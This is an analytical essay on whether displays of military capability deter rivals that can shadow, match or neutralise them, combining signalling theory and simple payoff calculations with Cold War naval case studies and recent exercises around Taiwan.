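# Whether showing a capability deters a rival that can follow, copy or counter it

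## How is a demonstration of capability supposed to deter?

A demonstration of capability, or display, is a deliberate, visible act that shows what a state or a firm can do. Familiar military examples include missile tests, naval exercises, parades and the stationing of troops abroad. A laboratory also makes a display when it publishes results from a new artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether or not it has a rival in mind. Governments often stage displays in the hope that an opponent who sees them will hold back. The opponent may also watch the new weapon closely, build one like it, or look for a way to make it useless. Whether a display restrains a rival with those options depends on how displays restrain anyone.

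Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something it has not yet done, by making it expect failure or punishment. Compellence means making an opponent stop or reverse something it is already doing. The US National Academies define compellence slightly more broadly, as causing an actor to take an action against its own preferences, and class both deterrence and compellence as forms of coercion. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, a state that gives way under compellence does so in public, whereas successful deterrence leaves only an absence of action. An opponent may also do nothing because it never meant to act.

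Any threat rests on capability (what the state could do) and resolve (its willingness to do it and bear the costs). According to *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a study of Chinese deterrence signalling, a coercing state has to convince its target of both, and parades, press coverage and demonstrations to foreign defence attachés serve to establish capability. Slantchev similarly argues in *Military Threats* that the opponent must think violence sufficiently likely if it refuses, and that fighting must look bad enough compared with what it is being asked to concede. He doubts that token gestures can do this, since gunboat diplomacy tends to fail unless the gunboats would make a difference in a fight.

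A state can make fighting less attractive to an attacker in two ways. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of getting what it wants, while deterrence by punishment increases the harm the attacker would suffer without changing that chance. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) treats them as competing uses of one military budget, with denial directed at the aggressor's forces and punishment at its civilian values.

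### When an attack pays

A small calculation shows where a display has to bite. The figures are an illustration and describe no real case. A rival wants a piece of territory worth V = 100 to it, and expects fighting to cost it c = 30, win or lose. Its estimate of its own chance of winning is p. It attacks if

p × V − c > 0.

At first the rival believes that p = 0.5, so an attack is worth 50 − 30 = 20 and the rival would attack. The defender then displays a new weapon, and the rival lowers its estimate to p = 0.2. An attack is now worth 20 − 30 = −10, so the rival holds back. Later it finds a countermeasure that raises p to 0.4. An attack is then worth 40 − 30 = 10, so the rival attacks.

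Attacking is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of winning, p, is above c/V = 0.3, so even a display that cut p from 0.5 to 0.35 would not have deterred it. The actual display lowered the rival's chance of winning by 0.3, but the rival needs to regain only a little more than 0.1 to make attack worthwhile again. The price of the countermeasure may still stop it. The attack is worth only 10 once the countermeasure works, so a rival considering only this war would not pay more than 10 to develop it. Once the rival has paid, though, the expense no longer deters it from attacking.

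Punishment raises c. With p at 0.5, the defender would have to make the rival expect costs above 50 to deter an attack. If it could threaten costs above 100, even certain victory would leave the rival worse off. A large enough threat of punishment can therefore still deter a rival that has found a countermeasure to denial.

The formula takes it for granted that the defender will fight, which is to say that it assumes resolve. Suppose instead that the rival puts the chance of resistance at q, and expects to take the territory for nothing if there is none. An attack is then worth

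(1 − q) × 100 + q × (100p − 30).

When p is 0.2, the rival's expected payoff stays above zero until q passes about 0.91. A display that makes war a losing proposition for the rival therefore still fails if the rival sees a one-in-five chance that the defender will give way. When p is 0.5, war itself is worth 20 to the rival, so even complete certainty that the defender will fight does not deter it. Certainty also fails to deter when p is 0.4, after the countermeasure. At least while c stays at 30, resolve cannot make up for lost capability.

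The comparison with zero also assumes that a rival loses nothing by holding back. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, takes up a point first made by the economist Thomas Schelling, that a threat needs an assurance attached to it. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will spare it. If the rival thinks the new weapon will be used to make further demands, and values holding back at −20, it does better to attack, even though the display has lowered the value of attacking to −10. A very impressive display may therefore be harder to pair with a believable assurance than a modest one.

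### Why strength needs proof

*Signals of strength* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that when military strength is difficult to gauge, a state may have to demonstrate what it can do before an adversary will believe it and before an ally will feel protected. Much of the theory of signalling concerns resolve instead, on the assumption that rivals can observe each other's forces but not each other's intentions. Montgomery notes that scholars usually assume states disguise or play down their capabilities, advertise them only for prestige, or use demonstrations to communicate interests and resolve.

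In the calculation, p is the rival's belief, and it may be inaccurate. By Montgomery's reasoning, a display should matter most when the rival is unsure of the defender's strength and has underestimated it. A rival that has estimated that strength correctly learns nothing from the display. One that has overestimated it may learn that the defender is weaker than it feared. If a disappointing exercise raises its estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.35, the exercise has removed the deterrent. Rivals also judge strength by more than staged events. In War on the Rocks in 2021, Montgomery treated perceptions of military power as a separate element of credibility and warned that past operations could influence assessments of future performance more than optimists allow.

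Many displays of capability also shift the balance of forces. A missile test mostly informs a rival, whereas moving an armoured division to the border both informs the rival and changes the balance. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models crises around this double effect. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, but it also raises the chance of victory, which gives the state more reason to go through with the fight. Slantchev can think of few military moves that only cost money; exercises far from any likely war zone might be one. Researchers still dispute which effect persuades the rival. *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, by Post and Sechser, contrasts theories in which visible action puts a leader's reputation at stake with theories in which it works by shifting the balance of power. Only tests against data can settle this disagreement.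 The answer would matter a good deal to a rival with a countermeasure, which can reverse a shift in the balance of power but can do much less about a leader's reputation.

### What a bluffer would not pay for

Weak states want rivals to think them strong, so a rival has reason to discount any display a weak state could also have made. A costly signal avoids this problem because a weak state would not send it *even if it were certain to make the rival back off*. Suppose being left alone is worth 40 to either kind of state. If the display costs a strong state 10 and a weak one 60, only the strong state makes it, so the rival can believe it. If it costs both of them 10, both make it and the rival cannot tell which kind it faces.

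Yoder stresses that a signal must be costly for a dishonest sender, though it may cost an honest one very little. Capability is therefore in some ways easier to prove than resolve is. A state that has a long-range rocket can launch it fairly cheaply, while a state without one cannot launch one at all. But a weak state can rig the test, or show a single prototype and let observers imagine a fleet. Spending money may reveal nothing. In the model of *Costly signaling in autocracy*, where a ruler faces a possible revolt, giving wealth to the citizens cannot show that he is willing to use violence, but shows of force can under some conditions.

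Where resolve is in doubt, the standard account is Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two ways of signalling it, sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends something now that it will not get back, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to carry out its threat, typically because a domestic audience will punish a leader who backs down. Fearon's example of tying hands is President Clinton's build-up against Haiti, which was so massive that it created heavy audience costs. Reiter traces this idea to Schelling, and lists binding alliance treaties and small contingents of troops among the means that Schelling and others described.

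Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costs by whether they fall now or later and whether they depend on the sender carrying out the threat. Fearon's two mechanisms cover only two of the four combinations, since sunk costs fall now whatever the sender does later, and tied-hands costs fall later and depend on whether the sender follows through. Quek adds installment costs, which fall later regardless, and reducible costs, which fall now but can be partly offset if the sender follows through.

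Quek's example for the first addition is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost, which can easily be the larger of the two. Quek puts the total price of the special infrastructure for holding nuclear weapons at existing local airbases at US$384 million, and the upkeep of a single base with 20 warheads at about US$260 million a year. The yearly figure is a rough estimate that spreads the projected cost of the whole arsenal evenly over its warheads. Unlike a sunk cost, an installment cost is one a government can stop paying, so a rival that expects the base to close in five years will discount it now.

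Bomb shelters are Quek's example of reducible costs. They do little on the battlefield, but a state that has built them will lose fewer people if war comes, so its threat to fight is easier to carry out and to believe. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 provides other examples. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. This was among the last reports the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement. Quek emphasizes the hospital order, but the same batch of intelligence also reported a very high American nuclear alert and a journalist's leak that intervention was close, so nobody can say how much the hospital order contributed to Khrushchev's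 decision.

The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* models reducible-cost signals, such as shelters and hospital beds, as lowering the sender's own cost of fighting without changing its probability of victory. Quek remarks that an opponent may answer a military move with one that restores the old odds, but that the threat is still more credible than before because the sender's cost of carrying it out remains lower. That seems right, but the rival may still not be deterred. In the illustration above, such a signal raises q, the rival's belief that the defender will fight, and a countermeasure that lifts p to 0.4 does not change q. But at 0.4 the rival is willing to fight anyway, so the signal no longer deters it, even though it is still evidence of resolve.

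Displays that shift the odds are also less reliable as evidence. When a signal only sinks costs or ties hands, the formal models have no bluffing in equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. In the published version of *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, the signal also changes the balance of power, which makes bluffing possible.

The condition on imitation can fail altogether. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Quek's grid to a state that wants to assure others it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The hard case is a state on course for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Even large sunk costs are close to worthless as signals in this case, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive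 attack before it secures the advantage, and so will accept any cost the restrained state accepts. The argument is theoretical and assumes an advantage that Patell and Guest acknowledge may never be possible.

### Shadowing, matching and neutralising

Shadowing means following a rival's forces or programme closely enough to respond at once. By itself it adds nothing to the rival's strength. It first changes the quality of the rival's estimate, which can move in either direction. For example, a crew that trails a new submarine for a month may come home with a lower or higher opinion of it. If the displayed capability depends on surprise, being followed reduces its value and p rises. Shadowing also makes holding back less dangerous for the rival, which will see an attack coming and so has less reason to strike first. A defender that only wants to be left alone might therefore do well to tolerate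 it.

Matching means acquiring the same capability, and its effect depends on what the capability does. In Slantchev's model, if striking first brings no advantage, each side's chance of victory is its share of all the forces mobilised. If both sides have 50 units, the rival's chance, p, is 0.5. If the defender goes to 200, p falls to 50/250, or 0.2. The rival needs only about 86 units to get back above the threshold of 0.3, so adding about 36 units undoes the deterrence the defender gained by adding 150. With about 133 units, the rival reaches the 0.4 used in the illustration. Slantchev also describes how such a contest can end in war, when each side mobilises enough to be willing to fight but too little to make the other give up. They then fight even though neither still misjudges the other.

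Copying a capability does not always counter it. A state that copies its opponent's air defences still has to get its bombers through them. Copying a weapon of punishment does not lower c either, because a rival with its own long-range missiles can still expect the defender's to land. But the defender would now face retaliation if it carried out its threat, so the rival may reasonably lower q. With p at 0.2, a fall in q from 0.95 to 0.85 is enough to make the attack worthwhile again.

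A rival can neutralise a capability, removing its effect, without acquiring it. Against deterrence by denial, neutralising raises p, as in the original example. Against deterrence by punishment, it lowers c. If the defender had threatened a punishment of 60 and the rival's interceptors and shelters cut it to 40, the expected value of an attack at even odds would rise from −10 to +10. A rival that neutralises gains no new means of threatening the defender, so it may cause less alarm than one that matches the capability. But it has to know how the capability works, and it may learn this from the display. States with secret capabilities therefore face the trade-off described in *Conceal or Reveal?* between the political gain from showing them and the military advantage of keeping them hidden.

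Matching or neutralising the capability takes time, and p stays at 0.2 until the rival succeeds. If the rival expects to succeed within a year, its best course is probably to wait, build and say nothing. The defender will not be able to distinguish that year of waiting from successful deterrence.

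## What happens when the rival follows the display at close range?

A rival with ships or aircraft nearby can begin shadowing a displayed force within days, whereas matching or countering it usually takes years. Navies shadow each other routinely, since warships of any state are allowed to sail close to one another on the high seas. From the 1960s the Soviet Union kept a squadron in the Mediterranean that spent much of its time following American ships.

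### Polaris and the Soviet squadron

In April 1963 the American submarine *Sam Houston* visited the Turkish port of Izmir during the first Mediterranean patrol by any ballistic missile submarine. It carried Polaris nuclear missiles, which it could launch from under water. In *A Tale of Two Fleets*, Goldstein and Zhukov (2004) reconstruct the Soviet side of what followed from Soviet memoirs and the unpublished diary of a squadron staff officer, Captain Yevgenii Semenov. They argue that the Polaris patrols made a permanent naval presence in the Mediterranean a central Soviet security interest. The missiles could reach Moscow or Leningrad from the eastern Mediterranean. American missile submarines had already patrolled off northern Russia, but the Soviet Northern Fleet was in its home waters there and could hunt them more easily.

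The Soviets had other reasons to come. In October 1962 they sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, and American aircraft trailed them from the Azores onwards. American warships forced three to the surface, and none reached Cuba. The Soviet navy then worked harder to build an ocean-going fleet. One of the squadron's senior officers later described its formal creation in 1967 as a response to increased NATO naval activity after that year's Arab-Israeli war. Still, one of the squadron's main tasks was hunting missile submarines, and six to eight Soviet submarines were usually at sea for that purpose.

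The Soviet navy was poorly equipped to track American missile submarines. The helicopter carrier *Moskva*, the first large ship built under its anti-submarine programme, carried at most 18 helicopters and handled badly in rough weather. Semenov recorded that its helicopters pursued American missile submarines in the Tyrrhenian Sea in April 1973. But a nuclear threat survives as long as a few submarines escape, and a navy that could trail all of them would have had good reasons to keep that secret. Aircraft carriers were much easier to follow, and Washington sent them when it wanted to make an impression in a crisis. The Polaris patrols thus helped bring a Soviet squadron into the Mediterranean. The squadron did little to weaken Polaris, but it made every later carrier display more dangerous.

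In September 1969 the Soviet squadron may have deterred an intervention by accident. More than 70 Soviet warships were in the Mediterranean for exercises when Muammar Qaddafi and other young officers overthrew the Libyan king. Britain kept tanks ready at its bases in Libya but would have had to fly in the crews, probably over Soviet ships armed with anti-aircraft missiles. An American carrier group headed towards the area, where a large Soviet force lay in its path. Neither Britain nor the United States intervened. Goldstein and Zhukov think it plausible that the Soviet ships made a difference, though they accept that Moscow had not timed the exercises for the coup. Washington had no defence pact with the king and might well have stayed out anyway.

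The Soviet display a year later was deliberate. In September 1970 King Hussein of Jordan was fighting Palestinian armed groups, Syria sent forces into Jordan to support the groups, and President Nixon ordered carriers to the eastern Mediterranean. The Soviet squadron grew from 47 to 60 ships. Its crews ran missiles onto their launcher rails in plain view of the Americans and tracked American aircraft with fire-control radar. At one point seven Soviet missile ships had the carriers within range. In response, American escorts with rapid-fire guns followed the Soviet ships, under orders to destroy as many missiles as they could before launch if fighting broke out.

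Within two days the Syrians had lost 120 tanks to Jordanian artillery and mechanical failure, and they withdrew. Neither superpower had to decide whether to intervene, so the crisis never tested what either display could prevent. American commanders came away worried about their weakness in the region. But on 9 September, before the Soviets took up battle positions, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Thomas Moorer, had already advised against large-scale military action, arguing that most American forces were tied up in Southeast Asia.

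### The *Enterprise* and the surrender at Dhaka

In 1971 Pakistan consisted of two territories with India between them. India was helping the eastern one, now Bangladesh, to break away. Full-scale war began on 3 December, when Pakistan attacked 11 Indian airbases. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, favoured Pakistan, which had been their secret go-between with China. India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August.

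Mishra (2015), in *Revisiting the 1971 'USS Enterprise Incident'*, uses declassified records to trace the American decision to send ships. On 8 December Kissinger told Nixon that helicopters from a carrier looked like the only way to evacuate Americans from Dhaka, the capital of East Pakistan, because Indian air attacks had made the airfield unusable. Later that day Nixon said he expected India to overrun East Pakistan and then attack West Pakistan. By the next day Kissinger had proposed sending ships to warn India and the Soviet Union, under the pretext of "prudent contingency measures". Nixon approved the deployment that evening.

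The result was Task Force 74, which consisted of the nuclear-powered carrier *Enterprise*, the amphibious assault ship *Tripoli* with a force of marines, seven escorts, an attack submarine and two supply ships. Its publicly stated purpose was evacuation. The Indian magazine Swarajya quotes an Indian official who received a copy of the American defence secretary's statement on 14 December as saying that the ships were going to the Bay of Bengal "for evacuation and other contingencies". Four British transport aircraft had already flown foreigners out of Dhaka on 12 December, except those who wished to stay.

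The ships were handled more like a display than a rescue. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, recalled an instruction to make as much of the passage through the Straits of Malacca as possible in daylight, where the world could see it. Kissinger also refused to let the American ambassador in Delhi deny rumours of intervention. According to Mishra, the force was meant to coerce India and the Soviet Union, reassure Pakistan and show China that the United States was a reliable partner. Kissinger had shown Chinese diplomats the force's course on a map and asked China to move troops on the Indian border, but China did not do so.

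Most of the Soviet ships that came to follow the task force set out too late to affect the war, but one group sailed surprisingly early. McConnell and Kelly (1973), in *Superpower Naval Diplomacy in the Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, calculate that the first Soviet anti-carrier group must have left Vladivostok on 6 or 7 December, before Nixon had ordered the *Enterprise* to move. The sequence below combines this estimate with the dates Mishra gives for the rest.

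| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 December | First Soviet anti-carrier group leaves Vladivostok |
| 9–10 December | Nixon approves the deployment; the *Enterprise* leaves Vietnamese waters |
| 12 December | Task Force 74 assembles near Singapore; Soviet diplomats tell Kissinger that India will not expand the war in the west |
| 15 December | The task force enters the Indian Ocean |
| 16 December | Pakistani forces in the east surrender at Dhaka |
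| 17 December | Pakistan accepts India's ceasefire offer in the west |
| 18 and 26 December | Two Soviet groups arrive from the Pacific |
| 8 January 1972 | The task force leaves for the Philippines |

Some Soviet ships were closer. A newspaper column by Jack Anderson, preserved in CIA files, quotes a secret warning of 7 December that a small Soviet group had begun moving into the Bay of Bengal. Mishra writes that when news of the American move spread, Moscow held back three ships that were near the Straits of Malacca on their way home. Soviet ships, usually more than one, then accompanied the task force throughout its stay. The captain of the *Enterprise* complained that the need to refuel his conventionally powered escorts held the force to 15 knots and made it easy to shadow.

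The two reinforcing groups cannot have stopped the *Enterprise* from rescuing East Pakistan. They arrived after the surrender, and the task force itself had reached the Indian Ocean only the day before the surrender. By 10 December, when the carrier left Vietnam, Indian forces had overrun about 60 per cent of the territory. But the Soviets could make India a promise in time. Their ambassador in Delhi dismissed the risk of American intervention and said that the Soviet fleet would not let the US Seventh Fleet interfere. This could encourage India even before the shadowing ships were in place, though it is hard to say how much encouragement India needed when its army was winning quickly.

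Diplomatic research cited by Mishra gives some support to the more interesting claim that the American display saved West Pakistan. Washington was signalling that it might intervene and might seek United Nations backing for a military action like the one in Korea. The General Assembly had already voted by 104 to 11 for an immediate ceasefire. On this reading, the combined pressure led Moscow to restrain Delhi. The dates do not rule this out, since a deployment can have an effect as soon as the opponent hears about it. Reports of the carrier's movement were circulating in India by 11 December, and the Soviet assurance came on the 12th.

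But the same sequence makes the carrier's effect very hard to isolate. Nixon and Kissinger also warned the Soviets through private channels. *Superpower Relations*, a study of the White House tapes and diplomatic exchanges, follows those channels through the crisis. And India may never have intended to attack in the west on a large scale. Mishra does not rule out such an intention, because India had moved two brigades to the western front by 11 December, but he still calls the American deployment unsuccessful. Kissinger decided to proceed on 12 December even though he already had the Soviet assurance, so the ships reached the Indian Ocean after India had reportedly agreed not to do what they were sent to warn it against.

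A military problem remained as well. McGruther (1974), in *The Role of Perception in Naval Diplomacy*, argues that such missions succeed more by making others perceive commitment than by what the ships could do in combat. He also asks what Task Force 74 would have done if India had continued the war, and why it went towards the Bay of Bengal when the territory at risk bordered the Arabian Sea. Tashjean (1978), in *The Barometer*, found that nobody seemed to have answered him. The carrier could almost certainly have beaten India's eastern fleet, which had one light carrier and a handful of escorts. It could have done far less about the land war in the west, which Mishra places 1,100 to 1,600 kilometres inland. In terms of the earlier calculation, Washington may have raised India's estimate of q, the chance that someone would resist, without much lowering p, the chance that an attack on West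 Pakistan would succeed.

The display did diplomatic harm whether or not it worked. Anderson (1971) wrote in the Washington Post, five days after the surrender, that the task force had failed to intimidate India and had strengthened India's ties with Moscow. Mishra finds that Indian resentment lasted for the rest of the Cold War.

Sending the *Enterprise* may also have pushed India towards nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *One War, Two Bombs?* (2010) lays out the case, which rests largely on the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam. He held that the Indian government had to assume the worst about a nuclear-capable carrier, and that this must have influenced Prime Minister Indira Gandhi when she allowed preparations in 1972 for the nuclear test that India carried out in 1974. But Subrahmanyam also recalled a dinner in late August 1971, more than three months before the *Enterprise* sailed,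 at which the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission strongly hinted that Gandhi would approve a test. George Perkovich, who wrote the most detailed history of the programme, is unconvinced by the case, as are two of the three other writers the article consults. The carrier perhaps strengthened an argument that the Indian government was already coming to accept.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union supplied the attackers by sea and air, and the United States began an airlift to Israel a week after the attack. According to *Superpower Naval Diplomacy in the October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Weinland, 1978), each superpower used its navy to support its side and to limit the other's involvement. Each fleet was therefore displaying force and following the other's display.

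The Soviets knew that war was coming and began evacuating their civilians two or three days before it started. By 5 October they had 58 ships in the Mediterranean, and the Americans had 48 warships there when the fighting began. The Soviet ships could fire 20 anti-ship missiles in a first salvo. On 7 October the carrier *Independence* left Athens for waters south of Crete, followed by a Soviet destroyer. As the Soviets began their supply effort, the squadron's flagship, a missile cruiser and three destroyers joined in trailing the American groups. Goldstein and Zhukov interpret this as a warning that the Soviets would use force against anyone who interfered with the supplies.

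Washington ordered the carriers to stay in a defined area south of Crete to signal American concern. The position would also help them intercept Soviet troops if Moscow tried to fly them to Egypt. But the order made the carriers much easier for the Soviet squadron to target, because a carrier's best protection against missile ships is its ability to move fast and far. Semenov wrote in his diary that the Soviets were in luck, with good weather and the Americans "maneuvering in one region at slow speeds". The carriers had also lost many of their escorts to the airlift, which needed ships along the route for navigation, air defence and rescue.

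The order made American resolve more visible by putting American capability at risk. If the carriers stayed, Moscow could see that Washington was willing to accept danger, but a Soviet first strike was more likely to succeed. If they moved west, they would be harder to hit, but Moscow might conclude that the United States was leaving. Washington faced this choice only because the Soviet ships were nearby. Forcing it was probably the clearest thing that shadowing achieved in the episode, and the squadron did so without firing at an American ship.

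Following was hard work for the squadron too. On 16 October two ships armed only with guns took over trailing the *Independence* from the missile cruiser *Groznyi* and a destroyer. The *Groznyi* had to go to an anchorage because it could not refuel at sea while under way, and Semenov envied the Americans their giant supply ship. The handover reduced the immediate threat to the carrier, which an American officer might have mistaken for restraint. The Soviets compensated a little by bluffing. Because submarines are so hard to see, the Soviets could easily fake one by dropping a grenade into the water as if signalling to it, and the Americans flew more anti-submarine sorties in response.

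The superpowers did not control everyone who might start a fight. On the night of 11 October, Israeli forces attacking the Syrian port of Tartus sank a Soviet merchant ship, apparently by mistake. Whatever warning the Soviet squadron was giving Washington, it had not protected Soviet shipping from Israeli missiles. Moscow stationed a destroyer off the coast, then authorised Soviet captains to fire on Israeli forces that threatened Soviet convoys. On 16 October two Soviet vessels shot at approaching Israeli jets.

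The superpower crisis peaked on 24 October. Two ceasefires had failed to stop the fighting on the Egyptian front, where Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that he and Nixon send a joint force to supervise the ceasefire, and said that the Soviet Union would otherwise have to consider acting alone. By then the Soviet squadron had 88 ships and could fire at least 40 anti-ship missiles at once. Moscow had put seven airborne divisions on alert and sent a group with landing ships to Port Said, at the northern end of the Suez Canal.

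Early the next day the United States put its forces on worldwide alert and ordered two more carriers to join the *Independence*. It also pressed Israel hard to stop, and Israel did. The Soviets called off their landing, reportedly at the last minute, and accepted a United Nations force with no troops from either superpower.

The most threatening phase at sea began after this settlement. On 26 October the squadron started exercises that used the American ships as targets for simulated attacks. By 31 October it had 96 ships against 60 American ones, and its first salvo had grown to 88 missiles. Three Soviet ships stayed close to each American carrier. Two were destroyers, one of them armed with anti-ship missiles, and the third was an intelligence ship that could guide missiles fired from elsewhere. Semenov described everyone as waiting for a signal.

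Neither fleet could safely wait for proof that the other was about to fire, because the Americans would have had to destroy the Soviet missile launchers before they fired, and the Soviets would have had to disable the carriers before their aircraft took off. Soviet officers trained for a "battle of the first salvo", and Semenov had called himself and his colleagues kamikazes because they expected hardly any ship to survive an American air attack. Shadowing can ease the pressure to strike first by giving warning, but in 1973 the ships were close enough to attack as well as observe, which mostly added to that pressure.

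Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet loses 40 by starting a battle and nothing if nobody fires. If the opposing ships are far away and fire first, it loses 50, because it can still fight back. At that distance, it does better to attack only if it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 40/50, or 80 per cent. At close range it loses 100 if they fire first, so the threshold falls to 40 per cent. An ambiguous radar contact that a captain could ignore at a distance may then be enough to start a war, even though neither government has become more hostile.

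On 30 October Washington let the carriers leave their area and move west, several days after Admiral Daniel Murphy, who commanded the American fleet, had suggested it. By then Washington no longer expected Soviet ground troops to enter the war, so the American ships regained their freedom of movement only after the signal had lost its purpose. Tension eased quickly, and the Soviet ships began to disperse on 3 November, although they resumed some anti-carrier activity a few days later.

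The Soviets prepared a landing but did not carry it out, and it is unclear how much the American display had to do with that. The Soviet navy was badly placed to land a large force, since most of its naval infantry was still in the Black Sea and its landing ships had been carrying equipment. Its commander resorted to asking for volunteers from ships' crews. The airborne divisions were a more serious option, and Moscow had freed transport aircraft that could have carried them. Israel's halt then removed much of the reason for sending anyone. The worldwide alert may have mattered, but so may American pressure on Israel, which gave Brezhnev much of what he was asking for.

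The Soviet record is just as mixed. Washington did not attack the Soviet supply lines, but there is little sign that it had planned to. Israel had also let Soviet ships carry Moroccan troops to Syria in April and July, before any wartime build-up, which Weinland attributes to prudence and complacency. The squadron failed to keep American reinforcements away or stop the airlift to Israel. Brezhnev's threat to intervene was more successful. It was compellence, meant to make Washington halt an Israeli advance already under way, and the advance stopped. The ships and the airborne divisions made the threat more believable, though the Americans also wanted a ceasefire for their own reasons.

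Goldstein and Zhukov contrast 1973 with the Cuban missile crisis, when overwhelming American superiority at sea let Washington largely control events. They argue that a more even balance let Moscow influence the pace and outcome of the 1973 crisis. This is convincing as a description of American options, but less so for the huge Soviet force of late October, since more than half of the missiles in the final salvo count arrived after the fighting and the diplomacy had ended. Their account also relies heavily on Soviet officers, who can tell us what the squadron intended and feared but not why Nixon's advisers made their choices.

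### Exercises and transits around Taiwan

Goldstein and Zhukov wrote with China in mind. In 2004 they thought its prospects for aircraft carriers were bleak, but they warned Washington against dismissing its navy and noted that Taiwan lies less than 100 miles from the Chinese coast. China now has three carriers and can follow foreign ships near Taiwan from its own ports and airfields, so it does not face the long voyages and scarce bases that wore out the Soviet squadron.

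China claims Taiwan as its territory and holds large exercises around the island, usually after a political event it wants to punish. On 29 and 30 December 2025 its forces rehearsed blockading Taiwan's main ports and fired rockets into the surrounding waters, in an exercise called Justice Mission 2025. Beijing described it as a warning to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to outside powers. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 130 Chinese military aircraft in the first 24 hours, and Taiwan's coast guard sent ships to stay with the Chinese coast guard vessels.

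Taiwan is the weaker side here, and following every Chinese movement is expensive for it. Its air force used to send fighters to meet most Chinese flights, but by 2021 it was tracking many of them with ground-based missile units instead, to save fuel and wear on its aircraft. Better tracking also cannot help the follower determine whether ships are rehearsing a blockade or preparing to begin one, because they would be in roughly the same places for both. In October 1973 a group of Soviet warships passed through the Turkish Straits after declaring a port visit to Italy, and then joined the squadron. Turkey knew exactly where the ships were when they passed, but it could infer very little from that about what they would do next.

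The United States sends warships through the Taiwan Strait to show that it regards the waterway as open to international navigation, and Chinese forces regularly follow them. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* at about 150 yards, according to the US military, and the American ship slowed to avoid a collision. The close pass made that passage more dangerous but did not end the transits. In February 2025 another American destroyer and a survey ship went through, and the Chinese military again announced that it had monitored them. The transits have not persuaded China to accept the American view of the strait.

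Chinese behaviour has changed more in the air. For decades, military aircraft from both sides mostly kept to their own side of an unofficial median line down the strait. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held major exercises around the island, and its aircraft have routinely crossed the line since. Taiwan has watched these flights closely but has not been able to restore the old restraint. Taiwan did not declare formal independence before the exercises and has not done so since. Beijing might count this as a success for the exercises, but Taiwan's government has said that the island is already sovereign and so has no need to declare independence. In November 2025 it proposed about $40 billion of additional defence spending.

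## When does revealing a secret capability cost more than it gains?

Washington usually wanted Moscow to see the carriers that the Soviet squadron followed, but other capabilities work only while the opponent does not understand them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. Such a capability exploits a weakness that the enemy could repair, so unlike a new tank, it may become worthless once the enemy learns about it.

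In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but it has told no one, so the machine deters nobody. The Soviets would have lost nothing by announcing it, since it would have worked just as well afterwards. Governments with clandestine capabilities face a harder choice, because revealing one can help a rival counter it.

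Suppose a government has found a way to make a rival's missiles fail. If it says nothing, the rival will plan on missiles that work and may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. If it claims the ability without evidence, the rival has good reason to suspect a bluff. If it proves the claim by disabling a missile, the rival will believe it and start looking for the fault. In this report's first calculation, p is the rival's estimate of its chance of winning. Silence leaves p too high, and proof lowers it only until the rival fixes the fault.

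Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long's journal article *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that they sometimes do, mainly in long peacetime competitions. In a 2021 International Security podcast episode, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explained why timing matters. In a major war, a state simply uses what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Peacetime gives a state longer to turn the rival's caution into a lasting change, such as in the forces the rival builds.

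Green and Long expect the decision to reveal a capability to depend on uniqueness and responsiveness. Uniqueness is how few other ways the state has of doing the same job. Responsiveness is how easily the rival could counter the capability once it knew about it. A state should hide a unique capability that its rival could easily counter. It has less to lose by revealing one that has substitutes and that the rival would struggle to counter. Long described the other two combinations, unique but hard to counter and replaceable but easy to counter, as more mixed.

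Green and Long illustrate the two clear cases with examples from the 1980s. East German intelligence sources reported an American electronic warfare programme, Canopy Wing, meant to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Washington did not signal it to Moscow, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the large, stubborn Soviet bureaucracy would have been slow to change its procedures. The second example fits the theory's account of costs, but it is weak evidence about deterrence because the administration wanted to embarrass Moscow over something it had already done.

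### An illustration in numbers

The figures below are an illustration and describe no real capability. Let d be the deterrent value that a state gains each year once the rival knows about a capability, and T the number of years until the rival has a countermeasure. Let q now stand for the chance of war (earlier it was the chance of resistance), and W for the wartime value that the state loses by revealing. Revealing pays if

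d × T > q × W.

With d = 5, q = 0.2 and W = 100, the expected loss is 20. Revealing brings in 5 for each year the rival needs to find a countermeasure, so it breaks even at four years. It is worthwhile if the rival needs ten years, because it brings in 50, but not if the rival needs only one, because it brings in just 5.

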